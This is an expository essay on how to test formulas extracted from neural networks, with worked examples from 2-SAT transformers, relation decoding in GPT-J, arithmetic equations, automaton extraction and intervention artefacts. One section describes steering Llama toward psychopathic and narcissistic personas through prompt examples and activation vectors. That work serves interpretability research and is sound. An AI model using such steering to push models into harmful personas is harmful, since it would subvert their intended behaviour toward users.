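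They applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is an expression such as

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

and the network has to say whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole expression true. Here, setting x₁ to true is enough. The team's expressions had ten brackets and up to five variables, which allows 32 assignments. The network was right 99.76% of the time.

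According to the team, the first layer collects the contents of each bracket. In the second layer, 34 MLP neurons test assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is active. This brute-force approach is feasible because there are only 32 assignments.

Many neurons responded to several assignments rather than just one, and for some neurons an assignment that satisfied the expression reduced the activation. The team tried two descriptions that predict whether a neuron's activation is above 0.5. The simpler one gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the expression. The other is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no checks on which assignments satisfy the expression, with at most four possible outcomes.

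| Test of the 34 neurons | Error with decision trees | Error with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pattern of active neurons differs from the real one | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Final answer changes when the program supplies the pattern | 1.28% | 0.29% |
| The same, without amplifying the activations | 24.9% | 13.5% |

In the first two rows, the decision trees predict which neurons are active much better than the lists do, but the lists preserve the answer better. A researcher who ran only the replacement test would have picked the lists, which get the internal state wrong for almost a third of inputs.

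The lists' disagreement rate of 0.29% is low because the network is right 99.76% of the time. Any correct method for solving 2-SAT would disagree with it on only about 0.24% of expressions.

The third row shows another gap in the account. When the program marked a neuron as active, the team set its activation to 2, although anything above 0.5 counted as active in the real network. Each neuron raises the score for "satisfiable" by roughly three times its activation, and the rest of the layer can lower that score by almost 6. A neuron at 0.5 adds only about 1.5, so it can't offset that drop alone. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that the real network may need moderate activations from several neurons in some cases. If so, the rule that any active neuron is enough is a simplification that works only when the activations are raised, as they were in this test.

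For the first layer, the contents of the brackets agreed on every test expression if "x₀ or x₁" counts as the same as "x₁ or x₀", which gives an ε of 0.004%. If order matters, ε is 84.9%. Substituting the program's version of this layer still changed the final answer on up to 4.2% of expressions, because the symbols leave out some of what the real activations contain.

Palumbo and colleagues also checked Nanda and colleagues' cosine account of modular addition. The original evidence resembled the two component axioms, but nobody had tested whether errors accumulated from step to step. The account passed with no failures. But for the step that computes the sine and cosine of the sum, Palumbo's team counted two states as equal whenever they had the same later effects. When they required the values to agree after rounding to one decimal place, ε rose to 1, the worst possible value. The lenient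 rule makes the test of internal values close to another test of the output, as the team partly acknowledges. For a formula that predicts numbers, reporting the size of the errors would be more useful.

### Calculating an edit from a linear map

A formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the change in activation that would produce a desired output. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* for facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", where Miles Davis is the subject, the trumpet is the object, and "plays the instrument" is the relation.

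Let s be the model's activation vector at the end of the subject's name, taken from a middle layer, and let o be the last-layer vector from which the model reads off the object. Everything in between is a complicated nonlinear function, o = F(s). For a fixed relation, the team approximated it by

o ≈ Ws + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector. Instead of fitting W to recorded pairs of s and o, they computed it from the derivatives of the network. Each entry of W is the rate at which one entry of o changes when one entry of s changes and the rest of the prompt stays put. Near a particular subject s₀,

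F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

which gives b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. They averaged W and b over eight subjects.

Getting a formula from a derivative is attractive because the derivative describes the effect of changing s, and so avoids the omitted-variable bias of a regression on natural data. However, it describes only very small changes. In practice, W, calculated from derivatives alone, underestimated the change in o, so the team multiplied it by a constant, β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J. This correction is fairly restrained because the team used the same constant for every relation.

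To derive the edit, suppose that the model currently produces o and we want it to produce o′. We need a change Δs such that

W(s + Δs) + b = o′

Subtracting Ws + b = o from both sides leaves WΔs = o′ − o, and therefore

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The offset b no longer appears. To change the model's answer for Miles Davis from trumpet to guitar, the team ran the model on Cat Stevens, a guitarist, and used the resulting output vector as o′. They then added Δs to the activation for Miles Davis and let the model continue.

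Inverting W directly works badly, for much the same reason that least squares found poor directions in the experiments of Emneby and colleagues. Suppose W multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the desired change in o is 1 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Inverting W gives a change in s of 0.5 along the first and 10 along the second, so nearly all of the edit would go into a direction that hardly affects the output. The team therefore kept only the strongest directions of W.

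### How well the linear map works

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model already completed correctly. For GPT-J, that left 5,474 of 11,089 facts. They scored the map on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top answer. Causality is the share of edits after which the new object becomes the model's top answer. Both scores are based only on the first token of the object.

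Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations, but for some of the others the map failed almost completely. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods the team tried reproduced its answers for more than 6% of them. The worst failures were mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for a single layer to encode them linearly.

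The edits did better than the predictions, with causality higher than faithfulness for almost all relations. For the selected relations examined across layers, the edit worked about as well as copying in the other subject's real activation. Writing o′ itself into the subject's position did not have the same effect, so the edit was not just inserting the answer there.

A formula can be better at changing an answer than at predicting it because the edit is an easier task. The edit starts from the model's own o, uses the model's own o′, and doesn't use b. It only has to push the output far enough towards the new object for that word to come first. The team also picked the layer and the number of directions separately for each relation. Faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84 across relations when the team picked the settings that gave the best edits, but the two scores agreed less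 strongly when it picked the settings that gave the best faithfulness.

Counting top answers also doesn't test the size of the effect. The edit above omits β, so if the true response is 2.25 times as steep as W, the edit is more than twice as large as necessary but would still count as a success. Regressing the observed change in o on the predicted change would test whether the predicted size is right. Another useful test is whether the edit that changes the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument to guitar also changes its answer for his birthplace.

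The linear map's faithfulness also depends on the layer and the prompt. For the relation "plays the sport of", the map worked on activations from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but faithfulness fell sharply after that. The team suspects that later layers discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. When they removed the words between subject and object, so that the sport came right after the name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

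The team also tested the linear map on misleading prompts, which stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top answer was true on only 2% of 11,891 such prompts, while the map, applied to the activation at the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer on 54%. The activation still contained the fact, but the model copied the earlier sentences instead. The map is therefore useful for finding facts stored in the model, but it fails to predict the model's output on most of these prompts because F depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on s.

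### A formula for the strength of an edit

The edits so far either work or don't. A dose-response formula predicts how much behaviour changes as an edit gets stronger. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for two ways of influencing a language model: putting examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt, and activation steering, which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector is the average activation over prompts that show the behaviour minus the average over contrasting prompts.

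The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including a psychopathic one and a narcissistic one. Each question gave a statement and asked whether the model would say something like it. The persona's answer was yes for half the statements and no for the rest, so a vector that only made the model say yes more often would not help overall.

With N examples in the prompt and steering strength m, the formula is

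log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are constants. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of the answer divided by the probability of the alternative, so 0 means 50%, and 2 means 88%.

The derivation treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that it should act as the persona or that it shouldn't. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. The constant b is the log-odds before any examples. Each further example adds less evidence, as earlier work on long prompts had found, so the formula raises the number of examples to the power 1 − α. The steering term comes from assuming that the model represents the persona along one direction, d, and that the log-odds rise linearly along it. Adding m·d to the activation then raises the log-odds by a fixed amount per unit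 of m.

Because the terms add up before the conversion to probabilities, a modest change in either one can flip the behaviour. With made-up constants a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities of the persona's answer:

| Examples in the prompt | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

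N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the made-up case this is 36 examples without steering, 16 at m = 1 and 4 at m = 2.

### Which points were predictions?

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour over many questions. They used tenfold cross-validation over steering strengths, fitting the constants to nine tenths of the strengths, predicting the behaviour at the remaining tenth, and repeating this until they had predicted every strength once. The predictions for the left-out strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's real probabilities. They calculated the takeover points from the constants, without fitting them separately, and these had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones.

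These are real predictions about interventions, which most extracted formulas can't provide, but they are fairly easy ones. Most left-out strengths lie between strengths used for fitting, so almost any smooth curve would come close. The procedure held out strengths but not prompt lengths, so it doesn't test whether constants fitted to short prompts would predict behaviour with long ones.

A correlation of 0.98 is also weaker evidence about steering than it seems. The probabilities range from near 0 to near 1 as the number of examples grows, so a formula that captured only the effect of examples would correlate well with them. A test of the steering term would have to use changes in probability caused by steering, with the number of examples held fixed.

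The formula also covers only a limited range of strengths, from −3 to 3 for the psychopathic, narcissistic and Machiavellian personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two nihilistic ones. Beyond some strength, the effect stops growing steadily, and the team focused on the range below that point. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. But the team got similar results with two other models about the size of Llama, and on a task with the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences switched.

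It is less clear how much this supports the Bayesian interpretation. Bigelow and colleagues say that steering changes the model's prior belief, while examples supply evidence. But the formula simply adds a·m, which could equally represent a fixed amount of extra evidence or a shift in the final logits unrelated to belief. All three interpretations give the same equation, and so the same predictions for every m and N.

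The data can test whether the effects of steering and of the number of examples add. If the formula is right, one unit of steering should shift the log-odds by the same amount whether the prompt contains two examples or a hundred. Adding a term for the product of m and N to the regression would check this, since its coefficient should be zero. The check would have to use log-odds because, with long prompts, the probabilities are close to their ceiling at every steering strength and would barely move even if steering still had its full effect on the log-odds.

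## Which constructed inputs expose a false formula?

The best inputs for exposing a false formula are ones where it and competing formulas make clearly different predictions. Natural data may contain few or no such inputs, so researchers often have to build them. Testing a formula this way requires only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs, not access to its activations.

### Grids, pairs and disagreements

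A full grid contains every combination of the values of the quantities in a formula. The quantities are uncorrelated on the grid, so a regression can separate their effects. A grid also shows whether the effects add. If the output has the form f(a) + g(b), then for any two values of a and any two of b,

output(a′, b′) − output(a, b′) − output(a′, b) + output(a, b) = 0

whatever f and g are. Four runs can therefore rule out every additive formula at once. The formula for steering and prompt examples could face this test, using two steering strengths, two prompt lengths and the log-odds as the output.

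Grids quickly become too large, since ten values for each of six quantities make a million inputs. They also can't separate two quantities when one determines the other, such as a number and whether it is even.

A design that takes less work uses pairs of inputs that differ in one quantity. Subtracting one output from the other removes every term in the formula that depends only on the other quantities. However, it is hard to change only one quantity. Replacing 9 with 10 in a prompt changes the number's size, parity and digit count, while replacing 10 with 12 changes only the first of these.

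Given two candidate formulas, the researcher can look for the input on which their predictions differ most. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If one formula predicts 10 and the other 30, at least one must be wrong by 10 or more, whatever the true value is.

### Testing equations for a language model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues extracted equations for how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, does arithmetic. They asked it to add or multiply two three-digit numbers, count the 1s in a string of six binary digits, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A script extracted the number from each reply, and symbolic regression then searched for an equation that gave the model's answer from the numbers in the question. These equations describe the model's behaviour, not its activations, so the natural way to test them is to change the input.

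For every task except counting, the correct equation was on PySR's list of candidates, but the scoring rule selected a different one. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the model is mostly right but makes some systematic errors. The selected equation is weak evidence for this interpretation. The score compares each equation only with the next simpler one on the list, so a long equation can be selected without being compared directly with the correct one. A number wrongly extracted from a wordy reply would also be recorded as an arithmetic error.

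The equation chosen for x₀ + x₁ was

answer = x₀ + x₁ · [1/(x₀ − 70.16) + 1.07 − ε·g(x₁)]

where g(x₁) stands for a longer expression that depends only on x₁, and ε is a small constant whose value the published table omits. The table also has no sign before the separate x₀, but only a plus gives roughly correct sums.

The fraction 1/(x₀ − 70.16) is small for most three-digit numbers and very large near 70. With x₁ = 300, it contributes the following amounts to the answer:

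| x₀ | Contribution of the fraction |
|---|---|
| 999 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 10.1 |
| 71 | 357 |
| 70 | −1,875 |

Without the ε term, the equation gives about −1,484 for 70 + 300 and 749 for 71 + 300. Calculating either answer exactly requires the value of ε, but the ε term is the same in both problems, so it cancels in the difference. The equation therefore predicts that going from 70 to 71 raises the model's answer by about 2,233. If Llama outputs 370 and 371, the equation is wrong for these numbers.

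A similar test is possible within the three-digit range to which the equation was fitted, which avoids the objection that the equation was never meant to cover 70. For 100 + 999 and 110 + 999, the correct answers differ by 10, but the equation predicts a difference of only 1.6, because the fraction shrinks as x₀ moves away from 70. An ordinary mistake could affect a single pair, so it would be better to use many pairs with x₀ just above 100 and x₁ close to 999. A random sample of problems would rarely test the equation there, because only 11 of the 900 three-digit numbers lie in the range from 100 to 110.

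The multiplication equation fails more dramatically:

answer = x₁ · [x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)]

The alternative to the equation is x₀x₁. For most values of x₀ the two are close. At x₀ = 500, for example, the fraction is about 0.06. They differ most where 31.3 sin x₀ is almost exactly 1.66, as at x₀ = 132, because the sine of 132 radians is 0.05308. The fraction is then about −660, and the equation gives roughly −105,500 for 132 × 200, where the correct answer is 26,400. Rounding in the printed constants could change the size and even the sign of this error, but the equation would still be wrong by at least 21,800. The data used for the fit probably contained no problem with 132 as the first number, because even one would have added an enormous error unless the model's own answer was similarly wrong.

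For counting 1s, a researcher could test every input because there are only 64 strings of six binary digits. The extracted equation includes the first four digits but not the last two. If the equation is correct, the model will give the same answer for 000100, 000101, 000110 and 000111, even though they contain one, two, two and three 1s. The researcher could check whether the answers are identical within each of the 16 groups of strings that share their first four digits.

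All of these tests would be cheap. The notebook for the experiment, SymTorch's *LLM Learned Operations*, is small enough to run on some laptops.

### Searching for counterexamples

A reader can find inputs that expose a false formula among the arithmetic equations by looking for a denominator close to zero. For more complicated descriptions, a program has to search for these inputs. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents such a search for recurrent networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. The paper describes each network by a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the symbol it reads.

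They built the automaton with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns from two kinds of query. The first checks whether a particular string should be accepted, which can be determined by running the network on it. The second checks whether the proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string that shows the error. No practical method can answer the second kind with certainty for a neural network, because there are infinitely many strings.

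Weiss and colleagues approximately checked L*'s automaton by comparing it with a second automaton built from the network's internal states. They divided the space of activation vectors into regions and treated each region as one state. Whenever the two automata disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If L*'s automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample and L* used it to improve the automaton. If the second automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and continued. Every counterexample found this way is real, because the network's own output contradicts L*'s automaton. But the search can stop too early, since two automata that agree with each other may both differ from the network.

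One test used strings of letters and brackets that the network should accept only if the brackets balance. The researchers trained two networks on about 44,600 strings each, with brackets nested up to 11 deep, until both networks classified every training string correctly. They then gave their search and a random search 400 seconds per network.

| Network | Search | Agreement with network on training strings | Greatest depth handled correctly |
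|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Disagreement | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Disagreement | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random | 94.19% | 3 |

The random search produced an automaton that agreed with the LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on 94% of strings but tracked brackets only to three levels of nesting. A random search rarely finds a string that would correct this. With 26 letters and two brackets to choose from, even "((()))", which has only three levels, comes up about once in 480 million random six-character strings.

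The search also found errors in the networks themselves. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. In 400 seconds, the random search found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start. Weiss and colleagues did not get a useful description of this network, because their last complete automaton had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training strings. They suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

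The method worked better on networks trained on randomly generated languages with simple rules. In 36 of 54 cases, it recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. In one case, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, so stopping too early is a risk in practice.

Abhyankar and colleagues apply a similar idea to equations. Their system tries to recover the differential equations behind a simulated process, starting from 20 measurements along one trajectory. In each round, a language model suggests up to three sets of mathematical operators, and PySR fits a candidate system of equations using each set. To find a starting point from which the candidates predict very different trajectories, the program scores ten points, selected from a random pool of 256, by the median disagreement between pairs of candidates. The simulator then runs from the highest-scoring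 point, and the new measurements go into the next round.

The system recovered the right form for up to 70.8% of the equations in one benchmark and 69.5% in another, which together cover 122 simulated processes. SINDy, an older method that works from a fixed dataset, recovered 20.1% and 10.2%. The methods also differ in how they search for equations, so this comparison doesn't show how much the choice of data helped. One bad candidate out of three can also distort the scoring, because it appears in two of the three pairs and can therefore determine the median.

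This work concerns simulated processes, but the same procedure would suit formulas for neural networks, because networks run quickly on any chosen input. PySR's list of candidates for Llama's addition included both x₀ + x₁ and the equation with the fraction, so a program could have looked for the disagreement near x₀ = 100 before anyone chose between them. The procedure could also be applied to the incompatible force laws that Vafa and colleagues extracted from one orbit predictor.

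Searching for inputs on which the candidates disagree can't reveal a mistake they all share. If every candidate omits the same quantity, they may all give the same wrong output. Weiss and colleagues reduced this risk by building one of their two automata from the network's own states. Including some inputs chosen without reference to any candidate is another safeguard.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

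Researchers can also test a formula on a whole set of inputs that differ from the original data in a known way. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to simplifications that researchers often make before extracting a formula, such as reducing activations to a few directions.

They trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of brackets with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The models had to predict which type of bracket should close a pair opened at least ten positions earlier. One test set used the same patterns of opening and closing as the training data but with different types of bracket. Others used new patterns or deeper nesting.

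The second layer's attention uses vectors of 32 numbers to select which earlier brackets to read. Friedman and colleagues calculated the most important directions of these vectors from 1,000 training strings and discarded the rest. A simplified model with only four directions gave the same answer as the original on almost 100% of familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. A researcher who checked only familiar patterns would have concluded that the network needed only four directions.

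The team's analysis suggests a reason. The simplified model retained a prominent feature of the vectors, whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost some of the information that distinguishes one even depth from another.

Another simplification made the model look better than it was. It restricted attention to the bracket with the highest score, whereas the original model spreads its attention over several. The simplified model matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting. On that set, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so the two must have given different answers on some strings.

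Friedman and colleagues found a similar but less uniform pattern in transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified attention matched the original less often in the new languages. The largest effect came from one attention head that seemed to help copy words from earlier in the function. After they reduced its vectors from 64 directions to 16, the model's predictions for repeated words agreed with the original's 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference, which the team suggests is because bracket types in real code are easier to guess from the surrounding text.

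These tests are relevant to the equations that replaced layers of Qwen2.5. Tan and colleagues fitted the compression and the equations to text from WikiText-2, then measured how much performance fell on other text from the same collection. They acknowledge that it might fall further on different text. Computer code or another language would be a good test, but so many things would change at once that it would be hard to trace a failure to a particular term in an equation.

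### Building an image from a neuron's formula

A formula can also suggest an input that should change the network's answer. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried this with logical formulas such as

(water OR river) AND NOT blue

for individual neurons in a network that classifies scenes. They used images in which people had labelled the objects, parts and colours at each pixel. A neuron counted as active wherever its activation was among its highest 0.5%. The formula was true wherever the labels satisfied it, and the score was

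IoU = (pixels where both hold) / (pixels where at least one holds)

which is 1 for a perfect match. The search started with single labels, kept the ten best formulas, extended each with another label, and repeated this until the formulas contained ten labels. The average score over 512 neurons rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for the longest formulas. That is still a poor fit. If a neuron and its formula each cover 100 pixels, a score of 0.099 means that they share only about 18.

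Some of these formulas nevertheless led to successful predictions. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the network classified it as a grotto, as did several other networks trained on the same images. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but was also active for ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", although this did not work on all the other networks.

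They did the same with a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and its activity pushed the network towards the answer "contradiction". The network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen". When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network's answer changed to "contradiction", although the new sentence may or may not be true given the first.

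It's impressive that such weak fits could lead to inputs that worked, but Mu and Andreas built the examples by hand and presented a selection, so they don't show how often a formula's prediction would fail. The igloo example was fairly reliable when they varied the size and position of the pasted image, while a similar one that changed the classification from street to fire escape was less reliable. A useful control would be to paste in objects of the same size that the formula does not mention. If a pasted sofa also changed the classification from corridor to clean room, the igloo example would be little evidence for the formula.

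### Why a change of input can't identify the cause

A successful prediction about a new input doesn't show that the quantity named in the formula produced the effect. In the earlier example, v is a noisy copy of u, and the network ignores v. No input changes v without also changing u, so the false formula y = 1.98v would pass this test for every input.

The same problem affects the neuron for "nobody". Adding the word changes many activations, so the network might have answered "contradiction" without this neuron. To find out, a researcher could add "nobody" to the sentence while holding the neuron at its value from the original sentence. If the network still answers "contradiction", the rest of the network is enough to produce the error. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

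A calculation can also show how much this neuron contributes, because it is in the last hidden layer and feeds directly into the answer scores. Each unit of its activation adds 0.047 to the score for "contradiction" and subtracts 0.117 from the score for "entailment", the answer that the second sentence follows from the first. If adding "nobody" raised the activation by 20, the neuron would raise the contradiction score by 3.28 relative to the entailment score. Dividing 3.28 by the total change in the difference between the two scores would give the neuron's share of the effect. This calculation doesn't work for a neuron in an earlier layer, because its effect on the answer depends on what all the later layers do with its activation.

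## When does the intervention itself mislead?

An intervention can make a false formula pass or a true one fail, often because it changes something other than the quantity the researcher meant to change. The simplest case is when two quantities occupy overlapping directions in activation space.

### Overlapping directions

Suppose a researcher reads two quantities from an activation vector h as u = p·h and v = q·h, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The vectors p and q have length 1, and their directions overlap, with p·q = 0.6. Adding q to h raises v by 1, but it also raises u by 0.6.

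If the network computes y = u and ignores v, this edit raises y by 0.6. The researcher may conclude that v has an effect of 0.6, when its true effect is zero. The formula describes the effect of changing v alone, but the edit changed both u and v. Ablation has the same problem, since removing the direction q from h also turns u into u − 0.6v.

The smallest edit that raises v by 1 and leaves u unchanged is

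d = (q − 0.6p)/0.64

This edit raises v by (1 − 0.36)/0.64 = 1 and u by (0.6 − 0.6)/0.64 = 0. Its length is 1.25, so it moves the activation 25% further than the first edit. For the network that computes y = u, this edit correctly shows that v has no effect.

But this edit may take the network to a state that no natural input produces. Let w be the component of h along (q − 0.6p)/0.8, a unit vector perpendicular to p. Then v = 0.6u + 0.8w, and the edit raises w by 1.25. That is an ordinary change if w has a standard deviation of 1 on natural data. But if u and w are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, then u and v have a correlation of 0.99 and the edit moves w by 12.5 standard deviations. The first edit would move w by 8 standard deviations. A smaller version of this edit, which raises v by 0.08, moves w by only one standard deviation, but it tests the formula only for small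 changes.

### States that no natural input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often produce divergent states, meaning states the network doesn't reach on natural inputs. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around zero. One input gives the state (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first neuron's activation from the first input with the second neuron's activation from the second input gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the natural region for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

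Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods. One adds the difference between two average activations. Another rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder, which describes them as combinations of learned features. The third is a version of distributed alignment search, the method that trains a direction on the outcomes of interventions. In all three, the altered states differed more from natural states than natural states differed from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' results wrong.

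Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computations. If the next weight matrix W maps a change δ to zero, then W(h + δ) = Wh, and nothing after that can differ. Later layers may also respond only to the sign of a quantity. Setting it to 2 instead of 5 then makes no difference, even if 2 never occurs alongside the rest of that state. But whether the divergence is harmless depends on the claim. The sign example supports the claim that the direction encoding the quantity matters, but a formula in which the output rises in proportion to the quantity would be wrong.

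Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show a harmful case. Four numbers feed three ReLU neurons, and the network classifies the input as A if the neurons' activations sum to more than zero. The intervention adds the average A state minus the average B state to each B state.

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
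| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both B states into A, so it looks successful. But it changes the first through neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input and plays no part in how the network normally recognises A.

As confirmation, the team moved the edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, and the network no longer classified it as A. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that point is the average of the two A states, and its total is zero, so the network doesn't classify even the average as A. The same move also reverses the result for the second B state, which never involved neuron 3.

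An edit like this can also have effects that the researcher's tests miss. In an extended version of the network, a number c from the context favours a third class, C. On natural states, C wins only when c is above 1.25, but after the edit to the first B state, it wins when c is above 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts with c below 0.75 would notice nothing wrong.

Grant and colleagues propose penalising divergence while training the alignment search. For each swap, they average the natural states that have the values the swap should produce, then penalise the distance between this average and the swapped state. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. On synthetic data with ten classes, training on a modified penalty alone cut divergence from 0.032 to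 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained with this penalty also worked better on classes not used in training.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. In the three-neuron network, for example, the penalty would push edited states towards the average A state, which the network doesn't classify as A. The penalty is also hard to apply to entangled inputs. If v₂ always equals v₁², no natural state combines v₁ = 2 with v₂ = 9, so the researcher has no states to average. The modified penalty treats each variable separately, which may ease this problem, but the team tested it only on synthetic data.

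### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The three usual forms of ablation are zero, mean and resample ablation, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same activation. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value from a randomly chosen input.

Suppose an activation h is 8 on half of the inputs and 12 on the other half, and the network computes y = (h − 10)². The natural output is always 4. Zero ablation changes it to 100, mean ablation changes it to 0, and resample ablation leaves it at 4. Resampling correctly shows that the output is the same whether h is 8 or 12. Zero ablation shows, also correctly, that the network relies on h being near its usual size. Mean ablation sets h to 10, a value it never takes, so the result describes a state the network never enters.

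Resampling can disrupt a network more than zero or mean ablation does. Suppose a network answers yes when u + h is positive. On natural inputs, u is 2 or −2, h is 3 or −3, and the two always have the same sign. The average of h is zero, so zero and mean ablation both make the answer depend on u alone, and every answer stays correct. Resampling gives h the wrong sign half the time, and because h is larger than u in magnitude, each wrong sign flips the answer and accuracy falls to 50%. Mean ablation shows that the network can answer correctly without h, while resampling shows that h determines the answer when the two signs differ. A researcher who reports only whether "ablating h" mattered leaves out which of these properties the experiment tested.

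### The subspace illusion

Patching a single direction can even make an unused quantity look like a cause. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output:

x → (x, 0, x) → 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron, h₁, varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it stays at zero on every natural input. Only the third, h₃, both varies with x and affects the output on natural inputs.

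Suppose a researcher takes the activation along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from a run with x = 5 and patches it into a run with x = 1. The activations along that direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds 2 to both neurons. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output by writing information about x from the disconnected neuron into the dormant one, which makes it look as if the network reads x from this direction.

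Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences like Zhang and Nanda's about John and Mary, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that the model uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this signal in the hidden activations of an MLP that the earlier work had not given a significant role. They also looked for one in the residual stream after the same layer.

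The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. The team could therefore remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and patch only the rest. The residual stream has no exactly disconnected part, so there they removed the part that doesn't affect the three main name-copying heads. In the table, a value above 100% means the patch reversed the model's average preference for the right name.

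| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction without the part those heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction has a large effect on the model's preference, but patching the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminates most of its effect. The residual direction passes both checks. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the MLP result, because the team tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so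 finding such a direction is not evidence that training put the signal there.

Alternatively, the MLP may contain two signals that normally cancel, and patching one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because their results suggest that such a direction exists in every MLP between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream.

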